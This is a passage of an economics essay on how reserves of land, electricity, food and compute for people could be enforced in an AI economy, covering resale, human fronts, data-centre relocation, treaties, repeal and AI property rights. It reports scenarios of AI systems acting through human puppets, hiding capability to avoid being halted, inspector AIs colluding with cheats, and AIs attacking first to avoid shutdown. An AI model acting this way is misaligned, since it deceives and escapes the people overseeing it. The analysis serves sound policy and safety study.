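The evidence from land probably overstates how much people holding reserved resources in an AI economy would lose from being unable to borrow more. Farmers used loans to make their land and labour more productive. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would have fewer good uses for a business loan, though they would still need money in emergencies. Selling permanently would also become riskier, since nobody knows whether a share of compute will be worth ten times as much in a decade or almost nothing. If wages had disappeared, someone who sold too early couldn't earn the money to buy back in.

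Some designs restrict sales without banning them. Frye, who worked on the land study, points to Mexico's 1992 reform, which at first let farmers sell or lease land only within their own community. Those who used their land productively could later get full title and sell to anyone, which led to larger, more efficient farms. A compute right could permanently keep a limit like the one in the first stage, so that people could sell only to other people and nobody could hold more than a few shares. But sellers would get less money because companies couldn't bid.

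Another option is John Roemer's 1994 proposal for market socialism, which Growiec and his coauthors mention as a forerunner of universal basic capital. Citizens would receive coupons to invest in companies through mutual funds, and could exchange one holding for another but never for cash. The unhappy Alaskan shareholder could then move to a better-run corporation, but the proposal would not help the tenant facing eviction.

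Reserves of food, water and household power are different because people need to use what is reserved. In the invented town with 100 megawatts, a family that sold its share of the 30 megawatts reserved for households would get cash but then have to buy power at the data centre's price. If it sold only the electricity it didn't need, it would gain some money and still have the power it needed. A landlord who held the share on behalf of his tenants might sell all of it.

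Rules about what happens to a right when people die or are born matter as much as rules about whether it can be sold. Ownership of Native American plots split into hundreds of shares because owners' rights couldn't be sold and passed to their heirs. In Alaska, Congress gave shares only to Natives alive on one day in 1971, so many younger people got nothing. A right that everybody gets at birth and that ends at death would avoid both problems, but parents couldn't leave it to their children.

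## Who could enforce a reserve?

Noah Smith wrote in his February Noahpinion post that reserving resources for people could be "easily done" through zoning and land-use policy. He's right about the first step, since Aurora's council managed something similar within a single meeting cycle. But a reserve has to last for decades while buyers offer more and more for whatever it protects, and Smith's post doesn't discuss how officials would manage that. They would have to decide what counts as human use, check that people follow the rule, cope with neighbouring places that have no reserve, and keep the law in force when repealing it would make somebody rich.

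### What counts as human use

A zoning rule controls how an owner uses land, but usually not who gets what the land produces. If a county reserved its fields for farming, a farmer could comply by growing maize for an ethanol plant, and a data centre could burn the ethanol in its generators. The field would then produce no food for people.

Growing maize for ethanol is an inefficient way to power a data centre. A bushel yields enough ethanol to generate roughly 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so an acre producing 180 bushels would supply about 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Solar panels on the same acre would generate about 70 times as much, assuming seven acres per megawatt and average output of a quarter of capacity. The likelier loophole is therefore a solar farm with sheep grazing under the panels, which the owner can plausibly call farming.

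To feed people, the reserve would also have to restrict who may buy the crop. In the invented one-acre example, reserved grain costs $33 a bushel because only people can buy it. If an ethanol plant could offer $60, the worker's $1,000 would buy fewer than 17 of the 20 bushels she needs. The rule would then leave her short of food, and landowners would still lose the data centre's rent.

Governments have some experience controlling who gets subsidised food. Americans on food stamps pay with a card in authorised shops, and the Department of Agriculture estimated that between 2012 and 2014 they illegally exchanged only about 1.5 cents of every dollar of benefits for cash. People would be more tempted to resell reserved grain, because they could buy a bushel for $33 and sell it outside the reserve for $100.

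Electricity has the same problem. Suppose the 30 megawatts reserved in the invented town serve 20,000 homes, which use 1.5 kilowatts each on average. If 5,000 households each put 2 kilowatts of AI chips in the garage and rented them out, the chips would use a third of the reserve, and the meters would record it all as household use. The simplest remedy is to cap each home's reserved power and sell anything above the cap at the market price. Officials wouldn't need to know what anybody does with the power, but a cap low enough to keep out the chips might also be too low for a large family with electric heating.

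People also use AI themselves, which makes a definition based on purpose hard to apply. A hospital may run AI on its own machines, and a data centre that answers patients' questions serves people too. Faivre and Cen (2026) face the same problem with a tax on AI's electricity in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether the power behind a search engine's results is AI-related if the results later help to train AI models. A reserve can avoid the question with a crude rule, which could cover whatever a home uses up to the ceiling and whatever food a person buys in a shop, and leave hospitals to a separate list.

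### Owners on paper

Buyers shut out of a reserve could pay people to hold rights for them. This happened with cheap irrigation water from US government dams. Congress meant the water for small farms, so it limited each owner to enough for 160 acres in 1902 and raised the limit to 960 acres in 1982. Congress's auditors reported in 1989 that one big California grower had put about 23,000 acres into a trust for 326 of its employees. Each employee's share was about 70 acres, well under the limit, and the company kept running the land as one farm.

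Companies could do the same with reserved farmland or power, and AI systems acting for themselves might too. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec et al.) mentions that such a system could operate through human "puppets".

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, uses an imagined case to show how hard it could be to find out who is behind an AI's actions. A phone assistant offers to speed up somebody's internet connection, then makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a swarm of cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI approved the connection.

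One proposal would have the law tie every AI action to a human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. This is "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling the AI agents themselves apart, so that a penalty falls on the one that broke the rule. The proposal would achieve both through the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and computing power, and it could act only by using a digital certificate that identifies it.

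The A-corp proposal doesn't cover reserves, but a register of A-corps would help to enforce one. If an AI agent bought grain for 10,000 households, officials could trace the purchases to an owner. However, every A-corp must have human owners, so a law that reserved farmland for "human-owned" businesses would let all of them in. A human puppet would also pass an identity check, since she's a real person with real documents.

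Limits per person are more effective against fronts than ownership checks are. If each home can draw only its own allotment, a data centre operator who wants the town's 30 megawatts has to recruit 20,000 households, which would be hard to keep secret.

### Fields, meters and chips

Land is the easiest resource to check. Officials can see a data centre from the road or in a satellite picture, and construction takes long enough that a council can stop it partway. Checking where a crop goes takes more work, but grain passes through a limited number of mills and elevators that already keep records.

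Utilities already record electricity and water use, which is why Faivre and Cen call both easy to measure. Jason Valenti, a product manager in Pennsylvania who says he isn't an economist, proposes charging a few dollars per metered megawatt-hour at sites with more than 25 megawatts of AI chips. He puts this at about half a cent for each hour that a chip runs. He would tie the charge to the electricity meter rather than to a company because, at the Stargate campus in Abilene, nearly all the companies involved have changed in two years but the load hasn't.

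His levy is far too small to keep power for households. At $3 a megawatt-hour, it would raise only about $1.9 billion in 2030, even if it covered all 649 terawatt-hours that Berkeley Lab's 2026 report forecasts US data centres will use that year. He wants it mainly to start a fund and set a precedent, not to keep power for households.

A cap on data centres would have the same gaps as the levy. A company could stay under a size threshold by building ten sites of 24 megawatts each. A data centre with its own gas plant may bypass the utility's meter, so officials would need to meter private generators. One building may also run payroll software, video streaming and AI chips on the same supply, and Faivre and Cen consider the AI-related power use much harder to separate.

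A town can enforce a reserve for homes without that information, because it only has to know that its households can get their 30 megawatts, whatever other customers do with the rest. In this respect a reserve is easier to run than a cap on AI or a tax on AI's electricity, and it can rely on meter readers and land registries. Faivre and Cen make a similar argument for taxes, pointing out that tax offices already have auditors, whereas governments struggle to hire the experts that AI-specific regulation needs.

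Compute is the hardest to check because chips are small and their owners can rent them out to users anywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers the risk that monitoring aimed at data centres would miss consumer hardware. If an AI boom multiplied production of that hardware, one buyer might collect the equivalent of 5% to 10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026 unnoticed. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which proposes permits for compute, suggests that if production looks likely to reach about twice today's level, governments could extend the permits to consumer chips, or manufacturers could redesign the chips so that nobody can train AI on them. Officials would need checks like these to guarantee everyone a percentage of the world's compute, as universal basic compute might require.

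### Would data centres leave?

Faivre and Cen expect that companies facing a tax on electricity or water may "shop" for the places that charge least, including abroad. A reserve could also lead companies to move if it left them too little electricity. This is a prediction, and there are few good measurements of how often data centres move.

Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by data centre companies receiving a state sales-tax exemption wouldn't have happened without it. That estimate depends on assumptions about what the companies would otherwise have done. Singapore's pause on approving new data centres is closer to an experiment. It began in 2019, when data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity, and ended in 2022, when applications reopened with tight limits. Developers then built rapidly in Johor, across the border in Malaysia.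 That looks like relocation, although Johor also had cheaper land and power and might have attracted many of them anyway.

A place's reserve of electricity or building land still works if a data centre goes to the next state. The place loses tax revenue and construction jobs, but its households keep their 30 megawatts.

Food is different because farmers can ship it. If one country reserves its fields and others don't, its farmers will want to export to countries where data centres have pushed up grain prices. The government would have to restrict exports, which raises food prices in other countries, so the reserve might protect one country's poor at the expense of another's. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments shielding their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in the world price of rice between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30% of the rise for wheat.

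In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing AI at the point of sale, so that the revenue goes to the country where people use a model and not to the one that hosts it. They would enforce the tax with audits and existing ways of monitoring compute. Although the paper doesn't propose this, a government could adapt the idea to reserves by charging extra for AI services from countries without them, much as the European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel. The charge would work only on AI sold to customers in that government's country, so data centres serving other data centres would escape it.

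### What an agreement between countries would need

A country can reserve power for its homes on its own. To limit the total resources that AI uses, it needs other countries to join, and they would have to agree on the limit, each country's share, inspectors, and a penalty for breaking the agreement.

Plan A covers most of these points with special zones for AI-run industry and caps on robots and compute. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, participating countries would monitor the zones much as they monitor data centres, and production of robots and compute could grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US limit would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Companies would pay around $200,000 for a permit to build one robot.

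That cap would not reserve electricity for people. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its server and cooling, so 5 billion of them would need about 7,000 gigawatts. Even if the chips of 2032 could do the same work with a tenth of the power, they would need 700 gigawatts, about one and a half times average US electricity use in 2024. The country would need an enormous new supply or a separate reserve of electricity for people. The zones come closer to a reserve than the cap does, because they would keep AI-run industry off all land outside them.

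The LessWrong reviewer thinks the limit on robots would be the hardest part to negotiate and sees no natural point on which countries would settle. On penalties, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists a mutual threat to destroy each other's compute among the ideas people will take from the plan. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that its creators put the chance of anything like it happening at 5% to 20%.

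Séb Krier objected that Plan A would let a "cadre of elites" cap the world's compute and create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because governments restrict supply. The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that its deal creates no global planner, and that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate bans on dangerous research in public. Krier's point about rents also applies to a reserve, because restricting where data centres can go makes the remaining sites more valuable. The owners of those sites will lobby to keep the restrictions and might become a reserve's most reliable supporters.

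### Buying out the voters

The owners of reserved land have the opposite interest. Suppose the data centre in the invented example now earns $20,000 an acre each year while the worker still earns $1,000. The 0.3 acre reserved for her brings its owner $1,000 a year, and would bring $6,000 without the reserve. Landowners could offer every voter $4,000 a year to repeal it and still gain $1,000 per person.

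The voter might well accept. Grain would rise to $200 a bushel, but with $5,000 she could buy the 20 bushels she needs and have $1,000 left. Data centres would then fill most of the fields. If a later legislature cut the payment to $1,000, she could afford only 10 bushels, and there would be no reserved land to go back to. This could happen without anyone deceiving her, because the deal is good for both sides as long as the payments continue. But she gives up the land at once and has to trust future politicians for the money.

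Smith's own argument for a national wealth fund makes a reserve look fragile. In the Noahpinion post, he wrote that a new government can cut taxes as soon as it takes office but is unlikely to sell the fund's shares, because doing so would crash the stock market. Repealing a reserve would instead make land prices jump, and shares in AI companies might rise as well.

Some reserves have lasted despite growing temptation. Since 1894, New York's constitution has required state-owned forest in the Adirondacks and Catskills to stay wild. The state can't sell or lease any of it without a constitutional amendment, which two successive legislatures must pass and voters must approve. Voters have allowed a number of small exceptions, but the forest has still grown to about 3 million acres. The forest's advantage over Smith's zoning is that the state owns the land, so no private owner profits from repeal.

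### Compensating landowners

The US Constitution requires governments to pay for private property that they take for public use. Zoning usually doesn't count as taking it. In 1926 the Supreme Court upheld the zoning law of Euclid, Ohio, against a landowner who said its land was worth $10,000 an acre for industry but at most $2,500 for homes. In 1992, in a case about beachfront plots in South Carolina, the court ruled that a government generally has to pay when its rule leaves an owner with no economically valuable use of the land. When a rule leaves the land with some value, courts usually follow a 1978 decision about Grand Central Terminal and weigh, among other things, how much the owner loses and what return the owner could reasonably have expected.

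In the invented example, the landowner at first loses two-thirds of the rent that the data centre would pay. That share rises to 83% when the data centre's earnings double, and would reach 97% if they rose tenfold. Farming still brings in some money, so the 1992 ruling probably wouldn't apply. What the owner expected when she bought the land could matter more. An owner who paid a data centre's price for a field has a better claim than one who paid a farm price, because the second still gets roughly what she paid for. Reserving land before AI companies start bidding for it would be cheaper and legally safer for a government.

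Voters can make reserves more expensive for governments than courts do. Oregon's zoning system, which dates from the 1970s, keeps about 15 million acres for farming. In 2004 the state's voters passed Measure 37, which required governments to compensate longstanding owners for value lost to land-use rules or waive the rules. Owners filed thousands of claims, and governments almost always waived the rules because they couldn't afford to pay. Voters narrowed the measure in 2007. The sums would have been far larger if owners had been claiming the difference in value between farmland and data centre land.

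### Setting terms while people can still refuse

Mohseni's two-period bargaining model helps explain the problem with the $4,000 offer. In the first period, people can still halt the move to more capable and independent AI. In the second they can't, and the two sides bargain again, with AI in a stronger position.

In an invented example, people and AI's owners each have 10 units now. If AI goes ahead, there will be 100 units, but people will have so little bargaining power that they'll get 6. People do better by halting AI, which leaves both sides at 10, even though both would be better off if people got 20 and the owners got 80. The owners would willingly promise people 20, but people have no reason to believe a promise that the owners can later break. If the owners could bind themselves to that promise, people would not need to halt AI.

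Mohseni expects a binding commitment to work best when people make it early, because its terms depend on each side's bargaining power at the time. He doesn't discuss reserves, but a reserve that's hard to repeal is one way to make such a commitment.

Waiting for a warning sign may not work either. In his model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then every capable system, including one that cares about people, gains by hiding its ability as long as hiding is easy enough. He advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. A reserve triggered by AI passing a certain test would have the same weakness. One triggered by rents or electricity prices crossing a threshold would be harder to dodge, since landowners can't easily hide what they charge everybody.

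Mohseni argues that if the law does survive until people have no leverage left, its enforcer must be either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. In the first case, it matters whether the other AI cares about people. The second is a form of alignment. So with a binding law, the question becomes whether the enforcer cares about people. If AI remains a tool, people depend on whoever controls it.

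Inspection could fail if the inspectors are themselves AI systems. Suppose law-abiding AI systems leave people 20% of the resources, and cheats leave them nothing. Inspectors catch three-quarters of the cheats and confiscate 40% of what each one holds, so a cheat loses 30% on average, more than the 20% it would give up by obeying the law. Now suppose the inspectors come from the same AI population, and those that cheat never report anyone. Once more than a third of the population cheats, inspectors catch fewer than half of the cheats, the average penalty falls below 20%, and cheating spreads until everyone does it. Mohseni therefore wants inspectors from outside the AI population. That's realistic for fields and household meters, which a person can check, but much less so for what happens inside a data centre.

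### Hanson's retirees

The economist Robin Hanson puts more faith in law. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country for retirement. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the locals to respect their property much more than to share their values. He expected that if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people, people's "retirement income" would buy them a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

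The implied reason is that robots who seized people's property would weaken a law that they all rely on. But powerful groups have often respected one another's property while taking other people's. American settlers had secure titles to land that their government had taken from tribes. Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* defended enforceable contracts between generations over strict control of AI's values, and one reader objected that property is itself only a social convention. Mohseni answers that institutions like these protect a weak party only while breaking them costs the strong party a lot compared with what it can produce.

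Hanson's argument also gives more reason to expect AI systems to respect title deeds than to respect a reserve. They would need rules of ownership to trade with each other, but they would have no use for a rule that keeps 30 acres in every 100 for people, and could drop it without changing the rest of their law. Anyone convinced by Hanson should therefore want people to own the land outright, or through a trust, instead of relying on zoning. His retirees also need to own something to begin with, because a data centre could legally outbid a tenant even if property rights were perfectly respected.

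### Property rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can, to reduce the risk of violent conflict. An AI company can switch off or reprogram any system whose goals differ from the company's, so a system able to resist has a strong reason to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to attack before it does.

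They model this as a game. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. With contract rights, the two sides can also make small deals worth 3 to each, such as computing power in exchange for a medicine. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

The model doesn't account for later gains usually counting for less. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just mean more deals were needed, but it can also reverse the result. If an AI values each deal 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 to it, and attacking is worth more. With millions of deals a day, the discount on each would be tiny and their conclusion would hold. Mohseni's objection is harder to answer, because he expects the gains from trading with people to shrink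 to nothing as AI stops depending on them.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can't keep the peace if AI becomes so powerful that it risks nothing in a conflict and needs nothing from people. They also accept that people lose their comparative advantage if AI runs short of something people need to live, such as energy. Smith's reserve is meant for this kind of shortage. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would become the limit again. But people would still have to get through the years before the reactors were running.

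Property rights would make AI systems easier to punish, because a system that owns something can lose it. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as logging what an AI uses computing power for and not buying weapons or political influence. A ban on buying influence would help protect a reserve from repeal. But AI systems that can own property can also bid for farmland in their own name.

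A government could enforce a reserve by letting AI systems own anything except reserved land, energy and food, and confiscating the property of any that evaded the rule. Many American states already restrict farmland purchases by foreign buyers in a similar way. As with those laws, officials would have to find buyers using somebody else's name.
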